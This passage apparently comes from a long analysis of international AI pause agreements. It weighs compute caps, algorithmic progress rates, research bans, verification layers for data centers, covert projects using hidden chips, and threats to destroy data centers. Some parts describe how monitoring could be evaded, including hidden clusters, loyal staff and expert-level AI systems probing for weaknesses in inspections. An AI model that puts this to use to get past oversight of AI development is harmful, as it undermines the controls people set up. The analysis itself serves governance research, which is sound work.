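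The critic from 2023 replies that a jump reduces the time available only if developers use up the overhang faster than AI would have advanced in the last steps to superintelligence without a pause. If those steps take two months in a race, as the AI Futures Project forecasts, a jump could shorten them by only a few weeks. People who expect them to take several years have more reason to worry about a jump.

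A cap could also leave more developers in close competition after it ends, because those who were behind would have caught up while it was in force. No company would then have a lead that it could use to take more time on safety.

Fast progress after a cap is much less dangerous if governments lift the cap because researchers have shown that they can build superintelligence safely. It is most dangerous if alignment is still unsolved when the cap collapses or expires on a fixed date.

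### Limiting chips or raising the cap in steps

Governments could prevent much of the overhang by limiting chip production along with training. They would need to limit total computing power, not just the number of chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that performance per chip in the leading systems grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year. If that rate continued and data centers replaced old chips one for one, the same number of chips would provide about 110 times as much computing power after ten years.

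If an agreement limited chip production, the supply of computing power would recover gradually after the agreement ended, even if governments lifted every rule on the same day, because companies take years to build chip factories. This protection doesn't depend on continued cooperation or require governments to dismantle existing factories. But a production limit would make AI more expensive for everyone who uses existing models, including hospitals and scientists. The MIRI draft allows such a limit but doesn't require one, so a large overhang could build up under that agreement.

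The alternative is to raise the cap in steps, as Plan A does with its moving ceiling. If the final training runs are to be F times as large as the cap allows, and governments multiply the limit by g each year, the transition takes

years = log F / log g

The limit would have to rise 500-fold to get from the MIRI ceiling to the largest runs of 2025. That would take about nine years if the limit doubled annually, or four years if it grew 4.5 times a year. If better chips also let developers afford runs 54 times larger, the total increase would be 27,000-fold, and annual doubling would take almost 15 years. Software improvements in the meantime would make each step larger in practice than the increase in operations alone.

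A government that can enforce a pause already has most of what it needs to raise the cap gradually. It knows where the chips are, and its inspectors can check a higher limit the same way they check a lower one. Companies might find a rising cap easier to accept, because they could do more each year. Governments also tend to keep parts of old rules, which makes a complete overnight repeal less likely.

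Governments may not control how the pause ends. One of them might discover a secret project or fear that a rival is about to pull ahead. A court might strike down the domestic law that enforces the cap, or a new leader might repeal it. Raising the cap in steps works well if the pause succeeds, but it requires governments to keep cooperating, and several of these events would end that cooperation. A limit on chip production would protect against a jump in capability whether the pause succeeds or collapses, so governments that doubt an agreement will last have a strong reason to include such a limit from the start.

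### Evidence that could settle the question

Chip companies and their customers already know roughly how many new chips are for training and how many are for running finished models, but outsiders have only estimates. If a cap took effect, quarterly sales would soon show whether other buyers were making up for the lost demand. Governments could then tighten production limits before much of an overhang had formed.

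Experiments could test how quickly developers catch up. *Cruxes for overhang* asks how much weaker than GPT-4 a model would have been if someone had trained it in 2018 with the same amount of computation. Researchers could try this now with 2018 methods, though they would have to avoid using anything learned since. A smaller experiment could compare two teams with the same final budget. One would scale up its training runs tenfold at a time, while the other would go straight from small runs to one a thousand times larger. If the second team did nearly as well, developers could probably use an overhang quickly.

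A better historical study would start with every case in which an outside restriction held back a technology while its main input improved, regardless of what happened afterwards. These cases could include products that became easier to make when an important patent expired. The study could also record how each restriction ended. If governments usually relaxed such limits gradually, fear of a sudden jump would be a weaker reason to reject a cap. But if limits on strategically important technologies tended to collapse during crises, capping training without also capping chips would be hard to defend.

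## Whether better software would defeat a compute cap

Better methods and data keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability, so a fixed cap allows stronger models every year, and eventually the kind that governments wanted to prevent.

### How long a fixed cap lasts

Suppose a dangerous capability needs R FLOP today, the cap is C, and better software divides the requirement by g each year. After t years the requirement is R / g^t. The cap fails when this has fallen to C, so

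years until the cap fails = ln(R / C) / ln(g)

If the capability needs 10^26 FLOP today and the cap is 10^24, the requirement has to fall a hundredfold. Published estimates of g give very different answers:

| Yearly gain in efficiency (g) | What the estimate measures | Years until the cap fails |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Main training run only, 2012–2023 | 4.2 |
| 6 times | Leading models up to 2025, on many benchmarks | 2.6 |
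| 16 times | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025, median | 1.7 |
| 60 times | The same data, weighted average | 1.1 |

A capability that needs 10^28 FLOP today would take twice as long to fit under the cap. Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence needs, so the formula can't give a date for it, but it does show how hard it would be to make a fixed cap last for decades. Even if efficiency grew only threefold a year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would keep a capability out of reach for twenty years only if that capability needed about 3.5 × 10^33 FLOP today, seven million times as much as the largest training runs of 2025.

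### Where the rates come from

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a formula in which a model predicts text better if it has more parameters or more training data, and each passing year has the same effect as increasing both. They estimated that the computation needed for a given quality of prediction halved about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is about 5 to 14 months.

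The formula assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion piece by one of the study's researchers, calls this assumption clearly false and says that progress might be up to nine times slower than the study found. The study also leaves out everything developers do to a model after the main training run.

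The sixfold rate is from December 2025. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They assumed that

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

where k measures how much extra computation helps and b measures the quality of the software. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, and got about 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly saving is

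e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate of k comes from only twelve models in three families. Taken separately, the three families imply that the compute needed falls by factors of 4, 5 and 20 a year. The full uncertainty range runs from 1, which means no progress, to 50.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures progress more directly. For each of several scores on a general capability index, it tracks the least computation any model had used to reach that score, and calculates how fast this minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across the scores is a 16-fold reduction a year, and an average using weights the author chose by judgement is about 60-fold. Overall, the author expects a 20-fold reduction a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 200-fold.

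*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives estimates of how fast the computation needed to reach a particular score falls. These range from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year, which one critic took as a sign that the method is unreliable. The critic suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had inflated the result. When the author removed them, the average fell from about 60 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic also objected that newer models often reason at length before they answer, so they need less computation for training but more in use. The two made fairly similar predictions for one particular score. The author predicted that its requirement would fall by a factor of 20 in the year to September 2026, and the critic predicted a factor of about 13.

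The rates differ mainly because they measure different things. MIRI's estimate measures catch-up, which is how quickly developers can reproduce an existing model's abilities with less compute. One way to do this is distillation, in which the stronger model generates training data for a smaller one. The sixfold estimate excludes distilled models because it is meant to measure the effect of better software on the best models.

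Existing models used many times more than 10^24 FLOP in training, and the faster rate is the better guide to when people could rebuild them within that limit. The slower rates are more relevant to superintelligence, because there is no existing model to copy. Epoch AI's best guess for all training is 10 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. At 10 times a year, the cap in the table would last two years.

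### Whether progress would stay this fast

All these estimates come from years in which developers also made their training runs much larger. Under a cap, the runs would stop growing, and some software improvements help only large runs.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by replacing the components of a small modern transformer one at a time with older versions. Most of the newer components cut the necessary computation by less than half. Together with the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, they made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Even allowing for methods they didn't test, the team could explain less than a hundredfold gain at small scale between 2012 and 2023, whereas extrapolating the 2024 estimate gives 22,000-fold.

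Their explanation is that switching from the LSTM to the transformer helps more as training runs get larger. Developers also learned to use more training data for a model of a given size, which helps large runs most. At 2023 training sizes, these two changes make up 88% of the gains the team could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

A hundredfold gain over eleven years is only about 1.5 times a year, and at that rate the cap in the table would last eleven years. But a cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow runs far larger than those in these experiments. Developers could keep using the transformer at a size where it works very well and look for other methods that help at that size. They would lose only the improvements that need still larger runs, so progress would probably slow, but it is unclear by how much. The evidence is also thin, since the largest model in the experiments had 29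 million parameters and the team extrapolated its results across several orders of magnitude.

Better data may matter more than better algorithms. Epoch AI points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain would make the newer design a million times as efficient, yet the two networks don't look that different. It suspects that most of the progress came from cleaner and more targeted training data, some of it written by other models. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities for 3% of the computation. The 3% doesn't include the computation used to train the teacher, but most proposed caps would leave existing models in use, and these could serve as teachers that help smaller models approach their level. It is less certain how far this could take a model beyond its teachers.

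Researchers also need chips to find new methods. Aaron Scher, the first author of MIRI's draft agreement, cites a study by his colleague Peter Barnett of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had come up with about half of them on fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, half the size of the largest cluster the draft would leave unmonitored. But a University of Chicago team reports in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest advances took a lot of computation to develop and confirm. Engineers at AI companies also say that many ideas work in small experiments and then fail in large ones. A cap on training runs would leave many small experiments legal but make it hard to tell which results would hold at larger scale.

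Progress doesn't always come smoothly, either. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate that the transformer alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, with a range of 3.3 to 45.7, which equals nearly two years of ordinary progress at once. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 352-fold gain from an early transformer at 2023 training sizes. If they are right, one comparable discovery could use up the hundredfold margin in the table, and a government that had planned on a steady decline in the computation needed would get no warning.

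### AI systems that do the research

If AI systems take over AI research, past rates of software progress are a poor guide to future ones. Economists use a number r, defined so that doubling the total research done so far multiplies software efficiency by 2^r. If r is above 1, AI systems that improve their own software could accelerate progress without more chips, but if r is below 1, progress slows because each round of improvement brings less than the last.

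Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that if such a loop is possible, a lack of hardware won't stop AI from becoming extremely powerful very quickly. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. According to Epoch AI, some of them assume a threefold yearly gain in software, which is probably too low and makes r look too small, but they also credit researchers with gains from larger training runs, which makes r look too big. The author thinks a shortage of compute would probably prevent runaway progress, but gives about a 15% chance that automated research would improve software 100,000-fold in a year. At that rate, the cap in the table would fail in less than five months.

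A cap on training alone does little to stop automated researchers from improving AI software, because they are models that have already been trained. Anyone who wants a cap to last therefore has a strong reason to start it before such systems exist, or to control what existing ones may work on.

### Lowering the cap

Governments could offset the effect of better software by lowering the cap as fast as efficiency improves, as expected under Miotti's treaty. They would not have to judge which ideas are dangerous.

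Offsetting better software would be difficult because the cap would have to fall so far. At a sixfold yearly gain, a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would have to drop to 1.7 × 10^23 after one year and 4.6 × 10^21 after three, which is less than the draft by Scher and colleagues now lets anyone use without reporting it. To keep a forbidden run as slow as it is today, governments would also have to cut the limit on unmonitored clusters from 16 H100s to fewer than three after a year, and to a single chip after about a year and a half. Even at a threefold gain, the limit would reach one chip in two and a half years. Universities and small companies would then need permission for work that no one now considers dangerous.

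Small clusters are also hard to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well the main detection methods work on smaller sites. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can usually spot. With 1,000, its cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and with 100, the whole site fits in a 12-metre container. A hundred H100s would take almost eight months to perform 10^24 operations but only about three weeks to perform 10^23, so as better software reduces the number of operations required, more hidden sites could commit a violation.

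Koopmanschap and Barten find that two other tasks remain more workable as the cap falls. Inspectors can monitor declared chips individually however low the cap is, though this costs more as more people become able to break the rules. They can also keep tracking new chips from the few factories that make them. But the analysis leaves out gaming chips and ordinary processors, which would start to matter if the compute requirement fell far enough. Lowering the cap might work for a few years, but over decades, even at the slowest rate in the table, the cap would come to cover everyone's computers.

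### Restricting research

The alternative is to slow software progress, as the research ban in the MIRI draft is meant to do. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut the effort going into frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its former level.

If progress slowed in proportion to effort, a 90% cut in research effort would reduce the yearly gain from sixfold to about 1.2-fold, and the cap in the table would last 26 years instead of 2.6. The remaining researchers would probably progress faster than that, because they would drop their weakest ideas first and get in each other's way less. If progress slowed only with the square root of effort, the cap would last about eight years. In both cases, if people obeyed the restrictions, limiting research could gain more time than any realistic starting cap.

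Scher's June 2026 study examines whether governments could check this and lists 28 mechanisms. Eight are meant to detect secret projects, twelve to monitor organisations known to have the necessary skills, five to check what declared chips are doing, and three to keep dangerous methods and models from spreading. Not all of them are verification in the usual sense. One is for leaders to declare publicly that taking part in secret AI research is a serious offence even if a superior orders it.

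Governments could soon introduce several measures to detect banned research. They could reward and protect whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does when it pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects. They could interview researchers, as inspectors are already allowed to do under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and they could use their intelligence services. They could also require several employees of each AI company to sign a statement that no banned research is under way, which would cost little but would not work against a competent cheat.

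Scher prefers automatic checks for companies that have declared themselves. An AI system would read a company's code and report only apparent violations, so human inspectors would not need to see trade secrets. Other software would monitor what people ask AI models to do and flag attempts to use them for banned research. Both would have to work even when people disguise what they are doing, and the foreign government would need proof that the checks had covered everything.

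Inspectors could also look for unfamiliar methods in the code for large training runs. Someone who discovered a better algorithm on a small hidden cluster would be tempted to rent a large, monitored one to run it, and inspectors could catch them there. This may be the most useful of the 28 ideas because it doesn't depend on finding every small laboratory.

Other mechanisms still need years of work. Inspectors cannot reliably confirm which data a developer trained on, so they could easily miss banned improvements in data. Nobody can yet prove that a model cannot do AI research, which makes it hard to draw up a list of approved models. The study also leaves open which research to ban, and a vague rule would be hard to check with any of these mechanisms.

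The largest gap Scher identifies is secret data centers. A hidden project now needs skilled people as well as chips. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and any who take part might talk. Once AI systems can do the research, a project needs only chips and a copy of a capable model, so whistleblowers and interviews become much less useful. But monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal objections than monitoring people.

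Restrictions would also harm people who obey them. Scher warns that governments could use the same tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate science, and that well-meaning officials could do damage by writing bad rules. These risks are small for whistleblower programmes and large for software that records everything a researcher types.

### A new method from a small laboratory

Some critics of Plan A think its focus on large clusters is misplaced. They expect the decisive advance to come from researchers who experiment with toy models and publish what they find. Once such a method was public, they argue, tens of thousands of groups around the world might be able to build superintelligence on modest hardware, and no compute cap could stop them all. Plan A's rule that companies publish their research would help the method spread.

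Defenders of Plan A reply that most past progress depended on scale, so a small laboratory is unlikely to find a method that needs almost no computation. The results of Gundlach and colleagues support this argument, since most of the improvements that work at small scale were modest.

But discovering a method can take far less computation than making full use of it. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer was already 20 to 50 times as efficient as the LSTM in runs of about 10^19 FLOP. One H100 at half its top speed could do such a run in under six hours. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would therefore not have prevented the discovery of the transformer, though it would have prevented the largest models later built with it.

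A new method would defeat the cap only if it made it possible to build superintelligence with less compute than the cap allows. No gain that large has been recorded at small scale, but the record covers little more than a decade of work on similar kinds of neural network, so it is weak evidence about a different approach. Of the two policies, only research restrictions address this danger directly, and they would be hardest to enforce in a small laboratory with a few chips.

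## Whether a hidden project could overtake the pause

A pause also fails if someone breaks it in secret and gets far enough ahead. A government might sign an agreement but keep some of its chips for a covert AI project hidden from inspectors. The Soviet Union cheated on the ban on biological weapons, so neither the United States nor China would rely on a signature alone. A country might also refuse to sign and continue openly. The danger depends on how many chips the cheater has, how fast it can progress with them, and how long other countries need to notice and respond.

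### What inspectors could see

Only a handful of companies besides Nvidia and TSMC design or make advanced AI chips, including Huawei and SMIC in China and Intel in the United States. MIRI says three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) dominate the market for the fast memory these chips need. Under Plan A, the US and Chinese governments would tell the chipmakers to sell only to licensed customers, and each could send auditors to the other's factories. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, calls this part easy because it mostly tightens existing restrictions.

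Chips already sold take more work to find. Most are in huge data centers that use as much electricity as a power plant produces. An H100 and its cooling use about one kilowatt, so half a million in one place would draw about 500 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten found that smaller sites look like ordinary buildings, so inspectors would have to trace those chips through the manufacturers' customer records.

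Any of the researchers, engineers or technicians on a hidden frontier project might also report it. Such reports are less likely if a government chooses loyal staff, and they would be less likely still once AI systems could do most of the research, as Scher warned about research bans.

### Checking what declared data centers do

Inspectors who know where the chips are must still find out what the owners use them for. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification into four tasks: confirming that an owner trained and ran its models as it claims, that the models pass the agreed tests, that no undeclared work takes place at known data centers, and that no large data center is missing from the list.

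After interviewing 18 experts, the team proposes six layers of verification. Each complete layer could in principle verify an agreement on its own, so a cheater would have to evade all six.

| Layer | How it works | State in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips keep a protected record of what they ran, for confidential analysis | Some versions are common, but none is secure enough against a hostile government |
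| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted read the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared use | Needs suitable devices and a way to analyse the data |
| Sensors | Meters record power use, for example, and inspectors check that the declared work accounts for all of it | Needs sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and trusted computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can safely report violations | Ready to use, with uncertain results |
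| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Ready to use, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | Each government collects its own evidence | Already in use, but hard for other countries to check |

The three methods that rely on people need little new technology. Governments could probably cheat the three technical methods until engineers have solved the remaining problems and independent teams have tried to break the resulting systems. Alexander's estimate of a year or two for monitoring equipment therefore looks too short for all three technical methods, though simpler equipment might be ready by then.

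Baker and colleagues call the layers largely independent, but this is doubtful for whistleblowers and interviews, because both depend on whether the same staff stay loyal to the project. If three independent methods each had a 30% chance of exposing a project, their combined chance would be 66%. If the same loyal staff could defeat all three, the combined chance would be barely above 30%.

A low compute cap also requires very precise measurement. Ten thousand H100s at half their top speed perform about 1.3 × 10^25 operations in a month. A 10% error in measuring that work would be about 1.3 × 10^24 operations, more than Scher and colleagues would permit for an entire training run. Records from the chips themselves could eventually be the most precise measure, but existing chips may not be secure enough to provide these records, so governments might have to replace them.

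The scheme covers thousands of chips working for several months. That suits Plan A, which focuses on large projects. The stricter draft would also require finding clusters of just over sixteen chips, which the scheme doesn't solve.

### The chips nobody finds

The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Alexander reports its conclusion that a government with the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach superintelligence and gain a decisive advantage.

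In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the pause takes full effect in 2030, and an unrestricted race would have produced superintelligence by about 2031. The covert project would reach the level of top experts only around 2043 and superintelligence around 2044. One baffled reader of the announcement asked why one year of work should take more than ten, especially when companies have to publish their methods and a covert project could copy them.

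The project replies that computing power drives most progress. It assumes that the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses half of them for AI research. The open race would therefore have 200 times as much computing power for research as the covert project.

The group's published numbers for the hidden stock differ, though. A reader quotes an estimate from *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by a member of the group, that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's computing power (80% confidence) if it began a year before the deal. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, three times the number in the reply, before accounting for the chance of later detection. If Alexander's 1.5% refers to all the world's chips, it comes to three million.

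These numbers matter a great deal, and so does the relation between computing power and speed. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) about five times as fast, according to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. Other models assume that speed grows only with the square root of computing power, so a project with few chips loses less. The table applies both rules to a year of work at the open race's pace:

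| Hidden H100-equivalents | Open race's advantage in research chips | Time needed if ten times the chips means five times the speed | Time needed under the square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 200 times | 41 years | 14 years |
| 1.5 million | 67 times | 19 years | 8 years |
| 3 million | 33 times | 12 years | 6 years |

So "more than a decade" is reasonable under the group's own rule but not under the square-root rule with a larger stock. The table also treats the open race as one project, although several companies would split its chips. If the leading company had a quarter of them, the times in the top row would fall to 15 and 7 years. Published methods would also shorten these times, while chips that wore out and that the cheater couldn't replace would lengthen them.

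A stolen expert-level model would help a cheater more than published methods would, because only the two-month step from there to superintelligence would remain. Under the assumptions in the table, a covert project could complete that step in one to seven years. The planned pause at expert level lasts five years, so security at the data centers may matter as much as the search for missing chips.

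The hidden stock of 500,000 H100s is small compared with the rest of the world's, but in 100 days at half speed it could perform about 2 × 10^27 operations, around four times as many as the largest training runs of 2025 used. If every other developer had stopped below 10^24 operations, such a project could soon have the strongest model in the world. Partly for this reason, Plan A calls for legal computing power to keep growing, since a covert project can copy algorithms but not chips.

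The timing of the deal matters too. *Additional research for Plan A* describes the outlook as very good if the agreement starts a year before AI can automate coding, and better if it starts earlier. Covert projects would be much more worrying if the agreement started after coding had been automated, because the cheater could run automated researchers on its chips from the first day. The post says members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

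The group also expects inspectors to find a project of this size eventually. In its scenario, people are very confident by 2040 that no hidden project exists, thanks to reliable lie detectors and monitoring that protects private data. Neither technology is good enough yet. Reliable lie detectors would also give governments a new way to interrogate their own citizens.

### Countries outside the agreement

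Countries that openly refuse the deal could have far more chips than those that cheat in secret. By Forethought's figures, countries other than the United States and China hold about 12% of the world's computing power before the deal in Plan A. That would be 24 million H100-equivalents, sixteen times the median hidden stock.

MIRI therefore thinks it is vital that countries with many chips join. Members would share their computing clusters for useful work, and richer members would pay part of the monitoring costs of poorer ones. Countries that refused to join could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them, and members could ban imports of their AI services. The chips those countries already had would gradually wear out.

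Members would also make it illegal for their citizens to fund, teach or carry out banned research anywhere in the world, and researchers who did so might face arrest. Governments would pay for AI developers to move into safer research, which would make them more expensive for a country outside the agreement to hire. Governments would also offer asylum to anyone who exposed a violation.

If a non-member still seemed to be approaching superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and then resort to sabotage, as they could against one another. Inspectors could visit a suspected site at 24 hours' notice if there were credible concerns, but a country that hadn't signed the agreement would have no duty to let them in. Members would then depend on intelligence agencies and defectors for information.

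MIRI cites as historical examples North Korea, which faced crippling sanctions over its nuclear weapons, and Iran, whose nuclear programme other countries have repeatedly sabotaged. North Korea got the weapons anyway, which is discouraging if a single superintelligence could end humanity, because a policy that stops most countries but not all would still fail.

The argument about chip supply is more convincing, provided China joins. MIRI thinks no outsider could make leading chips if China, the United States and their close allies cooperated. If China stayed out, the coalition would face a country already trying to build each part of the supply chain itself. MIRI also concedes that outside researchers might eventually find methods that cancel the coalition's computing advantage, though it expects that a country with few chips would need many years to do so.

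### The threat to destroy data centers

A government could cheat without hidden chips by using its declared data centers for banned work and hoping to finish before anyone stopped it. Plan A would deter this by keeping American data centers in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, within easy reach of the rival country. The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival to keep running. If either country caught the other cheating, it could withhold the messages and destroy the other's data centers.

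Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's critique, compares the growing stock of chips to dry tinder piled up around a fire. Under Plan A, computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times as fast, it would be 25 times as fast in 2033 and about 600 times as fast in 2040. An explosion that would have lasted a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and about a day or less in 2040. The rule probably breaks down before speeds get that high, because some experiments take time however many chips are available. But a response that took several days could still be too late.

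Inspectors would have to detect a violation reliably within hours, while the other side might have millions of expert-level AI systems looking for weaknesses in the monitoring. Davidson proposes that AI systems everywhere refuse to look for such weaknesses. The response to a violation would have to be just as fast, so he would also ban each country's armed forces from the area around its own data centers. If a third power such as Europe put some of its data centers where only America could reach them and the rest where only China could, neither could stop Europe alone, and each would have to trust its rival to help.

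Davidson worries most that leaders wouldn't carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects to be attacked in return. Here, a country that punished a cheater would expect to lose its own data centers, so it would have a reason to do nothing. Both sides would also have to destroy the factories and robots that could quickly replace the chips, and by then those factories and robots would make up most of the economy.

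China would have another reason to hold back, because mutual destruction would leave it further behind the United States in computing power. In 2040 it would have a little more than half as much as the United States. If only the chips in storage were left, it would have about a tenth as much.

Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could order the attack without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then trigger an attack that would destroy most of two economies and that no leader could call off. Governments would probably accept a smaller stock of chips more readily than this arrangement.

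How much this weakens Plan A depends on how dangerous AI would be without it. Davidson points out that if a race would almost certainly kill everyone, a faster intelligence explosion after a failed deal adds little risk. If the risk from a race were 10%, and a shortage of computing power would have prevented an explosion, the extra chips could make a failed pause much worse than no pause.

### Why the time to respond shrinks

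Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out how long rivals would have to answer a secret advance, and when that time becomes too short for an agreement to hold. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, imagines a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. They pause just as AI becomes able to automate machine learning engineering, and plan to stay paused for 36 months. If the follower cheats while the leader waits, its capability grows each month by

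own research + 0.106 × the remaining gap

The second term represents ideas that spread from the leader. These ideas supply 81% of the follower's progress at first, but their contribution shrinks as the gap closes, and the follower then has to rely on its own slower research. The follower therefore needs 12 months to close a six-month gap.

In the model, both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so their computing power doubles every six months. Research speed grows with the square root of computing power. After two years, the follower has 16 times as much computing power and does research four times as fast. If it starts cheating after one year, it catches up in 8.61 months. That falls to 7.1 months if it starts after eighteen months and 5.74 if it starts after two years. The visible gap between the countries stays the same throughout the pause, so a government that watched only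 the gap would miss that a cheater could close it increasingly quickly.

The response window is this catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme, which Gan sets at zero in the main example. To find how long a window the agreement needs, the model gives each outcome a value. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 0.6 if it waits while the other succeeds. A cheater caught in time faces a race. If the chance of being caught is P, cheating doesn't pay as long as

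1.0 × P + 3.2 × (1 − P) ≤ 2.5

P ≥ 0.32

Suppose inspectors find a cheater at an average rate of m times a month. The chance that they do so within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−m·w), which reaches 32% when m × w is about 0.383. This much monitoring costs each country 27 × m. Neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains when both pause instead of racing, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The shortest workable window is therefore

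0.383 / 0.056 ≈ 6.89 months

After 18.9 months of the pause, the follower's catch-up time becomes so short that enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than cooperation is worth to the two countries.

Inspectors don't have to be very good to meet this standard. The chance of being caught makes cheating not worth the risk, but a country that cheats still has a 68% chance of success. People who fear that one successful cheat could lead to superintelligence would want a much stricter standard. To hold the chance of success to 10% on the same budget, governments would need a window of about 41 months, more than three times the window on the first day.

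### What moves the date

Gan calls the inputs illustrative. Nobody has measured what governments would gain from a pause or pay for monitoring, and the date changes greatly with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cooperation never starts |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
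| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Cooperation never starts |
| AI takes 36 months instead of 18 to get from automated coding to top-expert level at full speed | 19.1 |

With cheaper monitoring, the model stops at month 31.8 because too little of the pause is left for a cheater to catch up, not because the agreement fails. Matched safety research makes a joint pause more valuable by cutting the assumed risk of catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%, which shortens the window the agreement needs to 5.44 months.

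The date depends most on the growth of computing power and the cost of monitoring. Computing power that doubles every six months grows fourfold each year, somewhat faster than the recent 3.3-fold growth of the world's stock. In this model, the window shrinks only because computing power grows, so it would stay at its original length if governments held the total constant. But the model leaves out new algorithms discovered during the pause, which would also shorten the window.

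The model also counts a cheater as successful once it passes the paused leader, which may be too pessimistic. If the follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited the full 36 months, the leader would still reach top-expert level first, at month 39.6, because it has far more computing power. A temporary lead matters only if the cheater can use it to do something decisive, such as winning a war or disabling its rival's data centers.

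The leader also has to be willing to race once it catches a cheater. Gan assumes a fairly mild 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race, but the scenario behind the model puts it at 80%. At 80%, the leader would rather keep waiting than race until month 6.1, when safety research has made racing less dangerous, so cooperation holds only from then until month 10.4. Davidson has the same worry about threats to destroy data centers, since a threat deters nobody if carrying it out would hurt the country that made it more than doing nothing would.

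### Eighteen months against five years

Plan A would pause at expert level for five years, more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main example. But Plan A assumes that computing power grows more slowly than it does in the example, where cooperation fails after about ninefold growth. According to Forethought, Plan A assumes that the world's stock of computing power grows by 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year from 2034, or about 26% to 100%. Ninefold growth would then take 3.2 to 9.5 years, or 4.7 years at the middle rate. This rough conversion suggests that the planned pause is near the limit of cooperation rather than far beyond it.

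Other differences are less favourable to Plan A. Lagging countries would catch up to the common ceiling, so the countries would be more like equals than like a leader and a follower. Between equals, a cheater takes the lead immediately, so whether cooperation holds depends on how big a lead would be decisive. In Gan's example, cooperation lasts until month 12.4 if a decisive lead is a year's worth of full-speed progress, and can't start at all if six months' worth is enough. If a two-month lead is decisive, because it is enough to get from the level of top experts to superintelligence, monitoring would have to cost less than a third of what Gan assumes before cooperation could begin.

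The two analyses also reach different timelines for covert projects, because the projects have different tasks. The follower in Gan's model needs 12 months to match a paused rival whose ideas keep spreading, while Plan A's covert project needs more than a decade for the much harder task of building superintelligence. The timelines differ this much even though the follower does only as much research of its own as it could with 1.7% of the leader's computing power, close to Plan A's missing 1.5%.

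At the start of Gan's pause, the cheapest monitoring that deters cheating takes an average of 31 months to find a cheater. Monitoring under Plan A would probably detect some violations much faster. Continuous monitoring of declared data centers could detect a large banned training run within days, if the equipment worked. Hidden chips would still take longer to find.

Governments therefore face a tradeoff in deciding how many chips to allow. If legal computing power keeps growing, a fixed hidden stock matters less each year, but a government that turns its declared data centers to banned work can finish sooner. Davidson leans towards freezing the hardware at first and letting software improve slowly, because governments could add chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy them. His main reservation is that capability gained from more chips is probably safer than capability from new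 software, partly because developers can run very large models that still reason in text people can read. Better software would also probably leak to covert projects. His approach makes more sense if inspectors can find nearly every chip, but if they are likely to miss a large stock, the growth in legal computing power under Plan A offers more protection.

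## Whether governments would agree, and whether the agreement would last

Every version of a pause needs the American and Chinese governments to want one, and in December 2026 neither did. But both had begun to talk about the dangers of AI, and President Trump had moved somewhat closer to supporting a pause since September.

### Where governments stood in December 2026

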